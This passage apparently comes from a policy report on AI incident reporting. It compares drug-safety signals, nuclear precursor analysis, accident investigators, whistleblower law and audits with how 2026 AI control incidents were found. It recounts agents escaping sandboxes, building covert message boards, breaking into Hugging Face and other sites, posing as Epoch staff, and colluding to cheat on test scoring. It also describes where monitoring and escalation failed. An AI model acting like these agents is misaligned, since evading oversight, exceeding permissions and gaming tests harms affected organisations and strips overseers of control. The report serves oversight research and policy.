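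If the signal still looks credible after the review, researchers can compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't, to find the denominator that the reports lack. Regulators sometimes act before these studies are finished. In July 1999, after 15 reports of blocked bowels in babies who had received a new rotavirus vaccine, American health officials recommended suspending its use. Further studies supported the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October.

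### Ranking nuclear events by how close they came

Disproportionality analysis needs several similar reports, but a nuclear regulator must act before similar meltdowns accumulate. Analysts in the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme can learn from a single event. They take what went wrong as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, allowing the core to overheat.

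The analysts use a model of the plant that traces the possible sequences from an initial fault to core damage. Anything that failed in the real event gets a failure probability of 1, or another value above its usual one that fits its condition. Equipment that worked keeps its usual failure probability, because a pump that started that day might not have.

A hypothetical plant loses its outside electricity supply once every 20 years on average. It has two emergency diesel generators, each of which fails to start 4% of the time. Both fail together 0.2% of the time. If both fail, the operators have a 5% chance of failing to restore power before the core is damaged.

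| Event | Calculation | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Outside power fails while both generators are available | 0.002 × 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Outside power fails while one generator is broken | 0.04 × 0.05 | 1 in 500 |
| One generator is broken for a month, but outside power stays on | (0.04 − 0.002) × 0.05 × 0.05 ÷ 12 | About 8 in a million |

In the third row nothing happened, so the analysts calculate how much the broken generator added to the risk during that month. The first 0.05 is the yearly chance of losing outside power, and the second is the chance that the operators fail. If the plant had found the fault after a week, the added risk would have been about a quarter as large.

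The NRC generally calls an event a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and a *significant precursor* if it is at least 1 in 1,000. The precursor threshold can be higher for events that shut a reactor down, to keep routine shutdowns from filling the list. All three invented events would probably count as precursors, but only the second as significant. None of them would have hurt anyone, so a system that ranked events by injuries would put them all last.

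The hole found in the reactor head at Davis-Besse in 2002 also scored as a significant precursor, at about 6 in 1,000. The NRC published its estimate more than two years after the discovery, so the programme was no use as an alarm in that case. It is better at showing a regulator which kinds of fault bring plants closest to disaster, and whether such events are becoming more common.

The accuracy of the probabilities depends on the model. Analysts can't use a model that leaves out corrosion of the reactor head to foresee that danger, and nobody has a reliable failure rate for a crew misled by its own training, as the operators at Three Mile Island were. These errors may distort the ranking of events less than the exact figures, since many of them affect similar events in similar ways.

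The same reasoning would have suited Route 4: asking what would still keep a helicopter on the route apart from a jet approaching runway 33. The answer was mainly that the pilots would see each other. The collision happened at night, and even in daylight, according to modelling Homendy cites, pilots closing at 120 knots don't reach an 85% chance of spotting the other aircraft until 12 seconds before impact.

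### What the two methods need

| | Disproportionality | Precursor analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Common format | Standard names for products and harms | Enough detail to reconstruct the event |
| Denominator | All reports on each product, then the number of users in follow-up studies | Equipment failure rates and the time a fault lasted |
| Analysts | Statisticians and clinicians | Engineers with a model of each plant |
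| Events needed | At least three or so | One |
| Power to act | Change a drug's label, restrict it or have it withdrawn | Order repairs or shut a plant |

NHTSA would have struggled to use disproportionality analysis on the ignition switch because it filed the same fault under several codes, so a ratio calculated from them would have compared the wrong things. The FAA had better data and more power, since it charted the helicopter routes and ran the control tower, but it had no agreed measure of a close encounter.

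The FAA was also judging its own work. Moving Route 4 or landing fewer planes would have meant admitting that its arrangements were unsafe and accepting more work or delay. The analysts in NASA's confidential scheme, by contrast, are independent but can't order anyone to do anything. A receiving body probably needs independent analysts and a regulator that must answer them in writing within a fixed time. Publishing the data also helps, because outsiders can then check the regulator's answer.

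### Why public AI databases miss internal anomalies

Nobody yet does this kind of work for AI on the scale of the drug or nuclear programmes. The AI Incident Database still relies mostly on news stories, although anyone can report actual or near harm and a leaderboard encourages submissions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that searches reputable news media. Sidhu and colleagues note that the OECD counts an event as an incident only if harm has happened.

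A near miss inside a company is very unlikely to appear in either public database. Suppose an AI agent in an internal test deletes files it had no permission to touch, and an engineer restores them from a backup. No journalist is likely to hear of it. If developers recorded a thousand such events in a year and told nobody, the databases would look the same as if none had happened.

The counts are also hard to interpret. A famous chatbot attracts more reports than an obscure one, so a rise in entries may reflect more use, more harm or more press interest. News coverage has the same effect in the PRR table, but these databases lack a large body of routine reports for comparison. They are still useful for studying harms the public can see, such as deepfakes and wrongful arrests.

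AI incident reports lack a common format. The AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that disclosure will stay unreliable until there are standards for reporting and analysing AI incidents. They also want reports from the businesses that deploy AI, because a developer that releases a model for others to run on their own computers may never see what goes wrong.

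Mandatory reporting to a regulator won't solve this if the forms suit a different kind of fault. The FDA had authorised 950 medical devices with AI or machine learning by August 2024, and *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* says it is unclear how well the agency's MAUDE database captures problems specific to them. A device that misreads scans slightly more often for some patients may never cause a single event that a hospital thinks is worth reporting.

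### Combining small events

Some proposals would have a receiving body judge small events together. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need international attention and tried them on ten cases. One criterion is based on the combined harm of incidents that share a root cause and fall within a set period. European financial firms already have to combine related computer failures in this way.

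Five of the ten cases met the criteria for escalation, two led to a lower-level alert and three were discarded. Two of the five reached the threshold for escalation only when individual images or conversations were grouped. One was a wave of sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. The other was psychological harm to people who talk to chatbots.

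This is a demonstration more than a test, since the researchers wrote the criteria, chose the cases and scored them. Neither of the grouped cases reached the required severity in any single category of harm on their numerical scale, so the decision to escalate seems to have rested partly on judgement. One of the three cases they discarded was a failure to escalate a credible warning.

Grouping by root cause also requires somebody to know the cause first. GM's stalling cars and failed airbags had the same cause, but for years nobody at the regulator knew it. A receiving body would do better to also group events by what people can observe, such as what the AI system did and which safeguard it got past.

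Some harms have no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show signs of risk such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Reporting every such conversation would swamp any agency. The researchers suggest setting a tolerance and escalating when the rate moves outside it, as banks do with fraud losses. No single conversation would reveal a rise from 0.07% to 0.08%, though it would mean about 70,000 more people a week.

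A tolerance can also make existing harm look acceptable, as NASA's limits on O-ring erosion did. The starting figure of 500,000 isn't necessarily a safe level, and it doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the problems, since some people in any large population have them. Companies would also have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI counts signs of mental illness, while Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential", and these measures can't be added together.

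If developers reported their internal anomalies to one receiving body, it could find patterns that none of them can see alone. Suppose six companies each have one agent in a year that switches off its own monitoring. Each company might reasonably call its case a one-off. An analyst with all six reports would look for a shared cause, perhaps a training method they all use.

Precursor analysis would be harder to copy. Nuclear engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and generators fail, but nobody has comparable figures for the safeguards around AI agents. Those safeguards may also fail together, because an agent that can fool one monitor may well fool another that works the same way. Until better figures exist, a receiving body could rank events by how many independent safeguards were left. An agent that got past two of three safeguards would then rank above one stopped by the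 first, even if neither did any damage.

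## Inspectors, whistleblowers and outside detection

A receiving body can analyse only the reports it gets. If a company keeps a warning to itself, the warning can still get out through an inspector who works on the site, an investigator who can demand evidence, an employee who speaks up, or an outsider who notices the effects.

### Resident inspectors

The NRC began stationing its own inspectors at American nuclear plants in 1978 and expanded the programme after the accident at Three Mile Island. These resident inspectors walk around the plant, watch tests, sit in on meetings and read the reports in the corrective action programme.

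Inspectors at nuclear plants don't depend on managers to pass on bad news. Federal rules entitle them to "immediate unfettered access", equal to that of regular employees, once they have identified themselves and met the security and radiation requirements. The plant must give them a free office, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming.

Inspectors who work at a plant for years may come to see it as its managers do. The NRC pays its inspectors itself, restricts their ownership of shares in nuclear companies, and moves them to another site after seven years at most. Plants' fees cover much of the agency's budget, but no plant can cut an inspector's salary.

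Inspectors also have limited time. At a plant where staff file 6,000 reports a year, an inspector who spent ten minutes on each would need 1,000 hours, about half a working year, and would still have to inspect the equipment. Inspectors have to choose which reports to follow up, so they can miss the same connections that the plant's staff miss.

Inspectors were on site at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant throughout the years in which acid ate into the reactor head. An NRC task force concluded in 2002 that the agency had failed to put together information it already had about the plant. The inspectors needed someone to recognise what the deposits and clogged filters meant, so better access would not have helped much.

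In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order for Davis-Besse to shut down by the end of the year so that workers could look for cracked nozzles. The company objected, and the agency's senior managers let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that they had done so largely to spare the company money, though the agency's chairman disputed this. Rotating inspectors can't prevent this kind of capture, in which a regulator comes to put the industry's interests first, because it affects the inspectors' superiors.

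Some regulators save money by letting a company's own employees inspect on their behalf. The FAA does this at Boeing, where selected engineers check designs against the agency's rules. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a House committee cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the engineers in this role who replied said they had felt undue pressure. These engineers could see as much as any resident inspector, but Boeing decided their pay and promotion.

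### Independent accident investigators

The NTSB, which investigated the collision near Reagan National Airport, has strong powers to gather evidence but almost none to enforce changes. Its investigators can enter an accident site, take custody of wreckage, copy records and recordings, and subpoena documents and witnesses. The board can't fine anyone, ground an aircraft or change a rule, so it issues recommendations. The Department of Transportation must answer those addressed to it within 90 days and explain any refusal.

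Congress took the board out of that department in 1975, on the principle that an agency can't properly investigate a department it belongs to. This is why the board could list the FAA's failures in the probable cause of the 2025 collision. American law also bars lawyers from using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives witnesses and companies less reason to withhold information.

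Investigators need technical help from the companies they investigate. The NTSB makes manufacturers, airlines and unions "parties" to an investigation, and their experts work on the evidence alongside its own staff. The arrangement gives the board knowledge it lacks, but also lets a company see the evidence early and argue for a favourable interpretation. In 2024 the board restricted Boeing's access to information about a door plug that had blown out of an Alaska Airlines jet, because Boeing had discussed the case with journalists.

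The same investigation showed that the board cannot use a subpoena to obtain evidence that a company never created or has already destroyed. Workers had removed the bolts that held the plug in place, but Boeing could find no record of the job and had recorded over the security video. AI developers would likewise need a duty to keep logs, since an investigator may arrive weeks after an agent has acted.

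Independent investigators also usually arrive after an accident, so they protect later passengers. A board's independence depends on politicians not interfering with it. President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before his term ended.

The closest American equivalent for software was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022. It had no subpoena power, and some members worked for technology companies. Even so, in 2024 it blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft for an intrusion into government email accounts. According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), the Trump administration cut the board in January 2025, so it did not exist when AI agents began breaking into other organisations' systems.

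OpenAI invited outside organisations to investigate the largest of those incidents. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated alongside the evaluation group METR, received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. This access was unusually good, but OpenAI gave it voluntarily. The investigation by METR (2026) mostly covered one week in July and left out earlier incidents and OpenAI's own handling of the case, whereas an investigator with statutory powers could have set its own scope. METR took no payment but received about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models.

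### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, and identified who first brought each one to light.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| The media | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
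| Auditors | 10% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |

Auditors and the financial regulator, who are paid to find fraud, together exposed no more of it than employees did. Employees had better information but strong reasons to stay quiet. Among whistleblowers whose names were public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost much of their responsibility.

Money seems to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the American government can sue on its behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Healthcare companies bill the government heavily, so their employees can often earn this reward. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% of those in other industries.

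Rewards may not explain the whole gap, because healthcare employees may also find fraud easier to recognise in bills and patient records. The study found no sign that rewards had produced a flood of baseless cases, which is the usual objection to rewards. But it covers only frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show how many employees saw fraud and said nothing.

An engineer who sees a worrying anomaly may be unsure whether it is dangerous and may know that no law forbids it, whereas an employee who sees fraudulent accounts knows they are illegal.

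### Protection for AI employees

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was written for AI companies. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025, would give whistleblowers wider protection.

| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors |
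| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or certain people inside the company |
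| Reward | None | None |

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and tell its directors about the reports every quarter. With such updates, an engineer in Bert Dunn's position at Babcock & Wilcox would at least have learned that nobody had answered the question.

Both laws cover more than illegal conduct, but SB 53 does so only for extreme dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Suppose an engineer finds that the company's agents have been trying to break into public websites to answer ordinary research questions. The engineer may think this is an early sign of something much worse, but would have to show reasonable cause to believe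 that it already posed a specific and substantial danger on that scale, which early signs usually do not.

The engineer might instead rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected violations of the law to the authorities. But it is unclear who, if anyone, breaks the law when an agent acts without instructions. If the conduct is dangerous but legal and falls short of a catastrophe, an employee who reports it may have no protection. The proposed federal Act would narrow this gap by protecting employees who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, without requiring a minimum number of deaths.

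Neither law covers a report to the press, to an outside researcher or to the organisation whose website an agent has attacked. SB 53 also leaves out contractors and most employees whose jobs don't involve safety, though one of them may be the first to see an anomaly in the logs. Many people therefore wait to speak until they leave. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". His complaint, quoted at length in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, was about culture more than any broken rule. A resignation may attract attention, but the company also loses someone who could have seen the next warning.

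Fraud law's whistleblower rewards would be hard to copy. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so even a 30% share would be at most $300,000 per violation. A senior AI researcher could lose far more in pay and stock by reporting. A reward large enough to matter would need a separate fund or much larger fines.

### Embedded evaluators and audits

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded outside evaluators, an arrangement that resembles resident inspection. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. At the end of that month, the blogger thezvi's *What Also Happened* still described hosting evaluators as something OpenAI was pledging to do.

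How useful these evaluators are will depend on their terms of access. The law lets a nuclear inspector enter a control room without notice, even if the plant objects. An evaluator who relies on a company's promise of access has to worry about losing it. This difference matters most when the evaluator finds something embarrassing, which is also when a report would be most valuable.

Evaluators also need access to more than the finished model, because most of the incidents disclosed in 2026 happened during training or internal tests. They would need to see the logs of those runs, the alerts from monitoring systems and the staff's discussion of them. Developers have good reason to protect some of this information, such as trade secrets and unfixed security flaws, and could ask an evaluator to delay or remove those details. But if the company can veto the whole report, an evaluator who finds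 a problem may be no more able to disclose it than an employee who has been kept from speaking.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* raises two further objections to outside testing, that evaluators may be unable to verify that a model is safe and that the company may have no obligation to listen to them. An evaluator with no power to stop a release can still be useful, as the NTSB is, if the company must publicly answer the evaluator's findings.

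Evaluators can cause incidents too. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, AI agents carried out malicious activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The institute notified GitHub before publishing its account, helped clean up, contacted others affected, and said it planned to have METR review the case. Embedded evaluators should have to report their own control incidents in the same way.

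Illinois's SB 315 requires annual outside audits from 2028. A law is harder to withdraw than a pledge, but yearly audits are slow. If incidents are spread evenly over the year, the next audit will begin an average of six months after an incident. Annual audits are therefore better suited to checking whether a company keeps proper logs and follows its own procedures than to catching an agent that is attacking a website.

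Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters a great deal. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a trial with the state regulator in 473 plants and published the results in 2013. Half the plants kept hiring their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements.

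Auditors hired by the plants tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was well above. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed to the improvement. A measurement of smoke is also easier to repeat than a judgement about an AI company's safety procedures. But a state could copy all three changes, and the third would be especially valuable in AI, where few people can tell a careful audit from a careless one.

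### Incidents that outsiders found

Several AI incidents in 2026 came to light because somebody outside the developer noticed them. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, reported about 18,000 agent posts on a German wiki. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who then looked for websites that agents had used.

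The nonprofit research lab Transluce searched the public records of urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses for security threats. Its paper, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), dates agent activity there to at least 6 March, about two months before the earliest previously known activity. It also reports weaker signs from November 2025. In May and June, agents tried to break into three public data providers, including an Australian government health site, while looking up ordinary statistics.

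A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) reported failed attacks on a US Department of Education site and on Library and Archives Canada. The researchers found no case of agents obtaining non-public information. But public archives contain only part of what the agents did, so finding no successful attack in them is weak evidence that none occurred.

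Unlike inspectors and auditors, outside volunteers need nobody's permission to look for problems. They are also hard to capture, since they have no contract to lose. But like the public incident databases, they miss whatever happens entirely inside a company.

Journalists can sometimes expose incidents that outside testers do not. In May 2026, during a test run by the security firm Irregular, Google's Gemini model guessed credentials and got into websites belonging to three real companies. Google did not disclose this until The Wall Street Journal approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). Google said it did not consider the episode an example of misalignment because the model had mistaken the sites for part of the test and had stopped each time. The three companies' websites were just as exposed even if that description of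 the model is fair, as it may be, and Irregular's involvement had not made the incident public.

### What Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs detected

In October 2026, AI agents attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, had been testing how the agents behave when they face an impossible task. It had asked them for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that didn't exist and told them never to give up. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes the incident, which both organisations noticed within a day.

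On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's real website for administrators' credentials and private records. Epoch noticed and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* recounts that over three hours Epoch received 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had set up. Trajectory found the activity in the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

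The two organisations moved the test to a copy of the site, but agents reached the real site again on 23 October. From 26 October, Epoch agreed to further tests knowing that the agents would have internet access. Trajectory suspended its tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* Epoch said that the agents had accessed no private data.

Trajectory acknowledged that it should have obtained Epoch's permission before the first test, and Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory is preparing guidance for others who run such experiments. The case shows that a warning travels faster when the operator reads its transcripts promptly and knows whom to call. It is weaker evidence of how often agents behave this way in normal use, because Trajectory had designed the task to provoke this behavior.

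### Why attribution matters

Epoch could see what the agents were doing before it knew who was running them. Most affected organisations never get a telephone call the next morning telling them who is responsible, and without one they can block an address but can't stop the agents.

| Incident in 2026 | Who noticed | When word got through | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents probe Epoch's website, 20 October | Epoch and Trajectory | Trajectory told Epoch on 21 October | 1 day |
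| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | It first spoke to OpenAI around 20 July | About 9 days from the start |
| Agents try to break into a US Education Department site, 17 June | Transluce, from public archives | Transluce told the department on 25 September | 100 days |

The July dates come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI agent hack*, and the June ones from Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026).

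A victim who knows which developer's agents were responsible can ask that developer to stop them, say what they took, and search its logs for other victims. Identifying the developer also lets the body that receives incident reports tell whether several incidents involve one company or many, and it settles who should pay for the damage.

Outsiders usually have to infer the developer from circumstantial evidence. Transluce linked two of its three May and June cases to agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own, because the targets, tactics and timing matched. It said the methods used in the American and Canadian attempts were consistent with that earlier activity, but that it could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. 444.hu's *Egy AI-ágens most egy kanadai és egy amerikai kormányzati oldalt akart feltörni* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was examining the findings and had briefed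 Canadian officials. A later entry in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists both the model and the operator as unknown.

A small calculation shows why Transluce was right to be cautious. Suppose six developers are equally likely to be responsible, and that a certain tactic appears in 90% of incidents involving one developer's agents and 30% of those involving any other's. Seeing the tactic raises the chance that the first developer is responsible from 17% to

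0.9 / (0.9 + 5 × 0.3) = 0.375,

or about 38%. Two more clues of the same strength would raise it to 84%, but only if they were independent, and agents trained on similar tasks may share several habits at once.

Developers could attach a digital signature to their agents' web requests so that websites could check who sent them. This would work for agents that behave as intended, but an agent that reaches a site through somebody else's service, as those on urlquery.net did, would arrive without the signature. Requiring developers to log their agents' internet activity, and to search the logs when an affected organisation supplies the time and target of an attack, would be more reliable. The organisation could then send the same question to every large developer without having to guess which one was responsible.

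Even that would not cover models that anyone can download and run, because their developers have no such logs. For hosted models, an affected organisation may need to identify both the operator, who can stop the agents, and the developer, who can change the model. In Epoch's case the operator, Trajectory, came forward. Trajectory says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not independently verified this. Google has been told of the findings, but Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* says it is not known whether the company has improved its safeguards.

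## What AI developers recorded in 2026 and when outsiders learned of it

Epoch AI learned within a day who was running the agents on its website. OpenAI took more than a week to learn that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble in late May. The break-in was a *control incident*, an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight.

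### What OpenAI's staff saw before the breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran them as agents in isolated environments, with some of the usual safeguards switched off so that the results would show what the models could do.

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in a software repository shared by many agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the repository became an unplanned message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around then, an internal team saw agents doing this and saw one using the message board.

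Staff had two more chances to see the danger before the breach.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did | Where the warning was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents were using a message board and going online without permission | The leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board in early July | Stage 4, escalation |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a cyber test in which agents were using the board to move through the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Stage 3, judgement |
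| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the repository | Staff rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July | Stage 3, judgement |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, although the agents' transcripts recorded the breach as it happened | They connected it with OpenAI's agents on 20 July | Stage 1, noticing |

As with GM's ignition switch, the information was split among different people. One team knew in May that agents were getting online. The responders of 27 June knew about the message board, but a week later it was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents. If someone had connected these two facts on 5 July, the takeover of the repository would have looked like the latest step in something that had been going on for weeks.

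Staff treated the takeover as a software flaw. They took the repository offline the same day and told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw on 6 July. Engineers routinely block flaws and tell the manufacturer. OpenAI had no comparable routine for agents that cooperate without permission, and it concedes in its report that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The agents were online again on 8 July.

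The weeks of delay may also have made the agents more dangerous, because OpenAI trained the model behind most of the attack while the message board and the internet access existed. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) notes that some models received rewards in training after they had used unintended methods, which can reinforce the habit. An anomaly left uncorrected during training may therefore become more frequent.

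OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Those signals are easier to pick out in hindsight, because OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents and its staff must have seen plenty of odd behaviour that led nowhere. But the responders of 27 June correctly worked out that agents in a hacking test were using an improvised channel to move through OpenAI's network, and decided that this was no reason to stop.

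### How OpenAI learned of its own role

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

Nobody at OpenAI had connected any alarm to the breach. The investigation began with an alert on 19 July about different activity, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. While tracing that activity, staff found login credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored elsewhere online. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in on its systems, and it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

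So neither company could have identified the attacker so quickly from its own records alone. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone on 19 July, the link might have taken even longer to find. According to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, the threat was over and the FBI had been alerted well before OpenAI noticed. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf gave Reuters the same dates for the breach as OpenAI did, so those dates don't depend on OpenAI's word.

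OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning to training and testing. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. No outsider has confirmed this, and an alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The on-call staff did not act on the alert of 27 June. A new rule for the people who receive alerts may be more useful. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so under that rule they should have stopped the test.

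### Employees who had asked for more monitoring

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reprints a New York Times report of 29 September about two OpenAI employees who e-mailed top executives months before the agents got loose. They worried that nobody was adequately monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The two employees said no new security measures followed.

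These e-mails got further than Bert Dunn's memo did at Babcock & Wilcox, because they reached people who could have changed the procedure. The warning never left the company, and it was lost at the seventh stage, where someone with the power to act has to use it.

The employees are anonymous, but the newspaper saw the messages. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, which the article discloses. A more serious limit is that the warning was general. The employees said monitoring was too weak, not that agents had built a message board or would attack Hugging Face. We also can't tell how many other general warnings executives received that year. OpenAI's spokesman said the company takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but needs to move faster on security.

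OpenAI's technical report supports the substance of the employees' complaint. It states that the company had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on agents doing internal coding work, rather than on research workloads like the tests. OpenAI closed this gap after the breach.

Outsiders who warned OpenAI about security flaws describe a similar reception. In July the security firm Hacktron showed that it could break into the company's systems. OpenAI's head of information security called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and the company paid them $6,500. In September a report from the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, sat in the official queue until one of the foundation's researchers contacted friends at OpenAI. Both flaws concerned ordinary computer security and had no known connection with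 the agents, but a reporting channel that works only for people with friends inside the company will miss most reports from strangers.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test scored them so that they could cheat on it.

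The investigation provides much less evidence about who at OpenAI knew what, because it did not cover how the company handled the case. OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in late May. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. The account of the missed warnings therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements and on what anonymous employees told journalists.

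The researchers were also short of time. They had agreed to two days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. To read about 1,300 very long transcripts in that time, each of the three researchers would have had to read more than 70 a day. They handed much of the reading to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) points out that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers had no access to the other, an unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents in the attack.

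Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that the team's understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" on the last of the extra visits, when OpenAI supplied a much fuller set of data. This reflects well on OpenAI, which chose to supply the data after the researchers complained of gaps. An investigation confined to the original two days would have reached partly different conclusions, and readers would have had no way of knowing.

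OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the text notes it. It also admits that the researchers' worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their judgement calls, although they stand by their findings. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited press reports that OpenAI had dictated the terms, and METR's own account largely supports those reports.

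### The German wiki

In the spring, other OpenAI agents built a message board on DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers that anyone can edit. Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, these had permission to use the web. They used the board to trade test answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that agents posted there under about 3,700 names over six weeks.

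Reuters broke the story on Friday 4 September, in an article carried by The Indian Express. It gives the following sequence:

- The activity began in May.
- The site's moderator started deleting the pages in June, and agents made backup copies. On 19 June one agent warned the others that a clean-up seemed to be under way.
- OpenAI officials learned of the episode "weeks" before the story appeared, according to two people familiar with it, and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach.
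- In late August a small group of researchers, now known as the Nightingale Collective, found the pages while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. They published their findings on 4 September.

OpenAI later confirmed the incident but did not say when it had learned of it. Some employees may have known early. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the posts stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers concluded that employees had probably found the agents and shut them down, which would mean somebody at OpenAI knew by about June or July. But Reuters describes repeated visits by employees after the episode, and employees who were only reviewing what had happened would leave the same record of visits.

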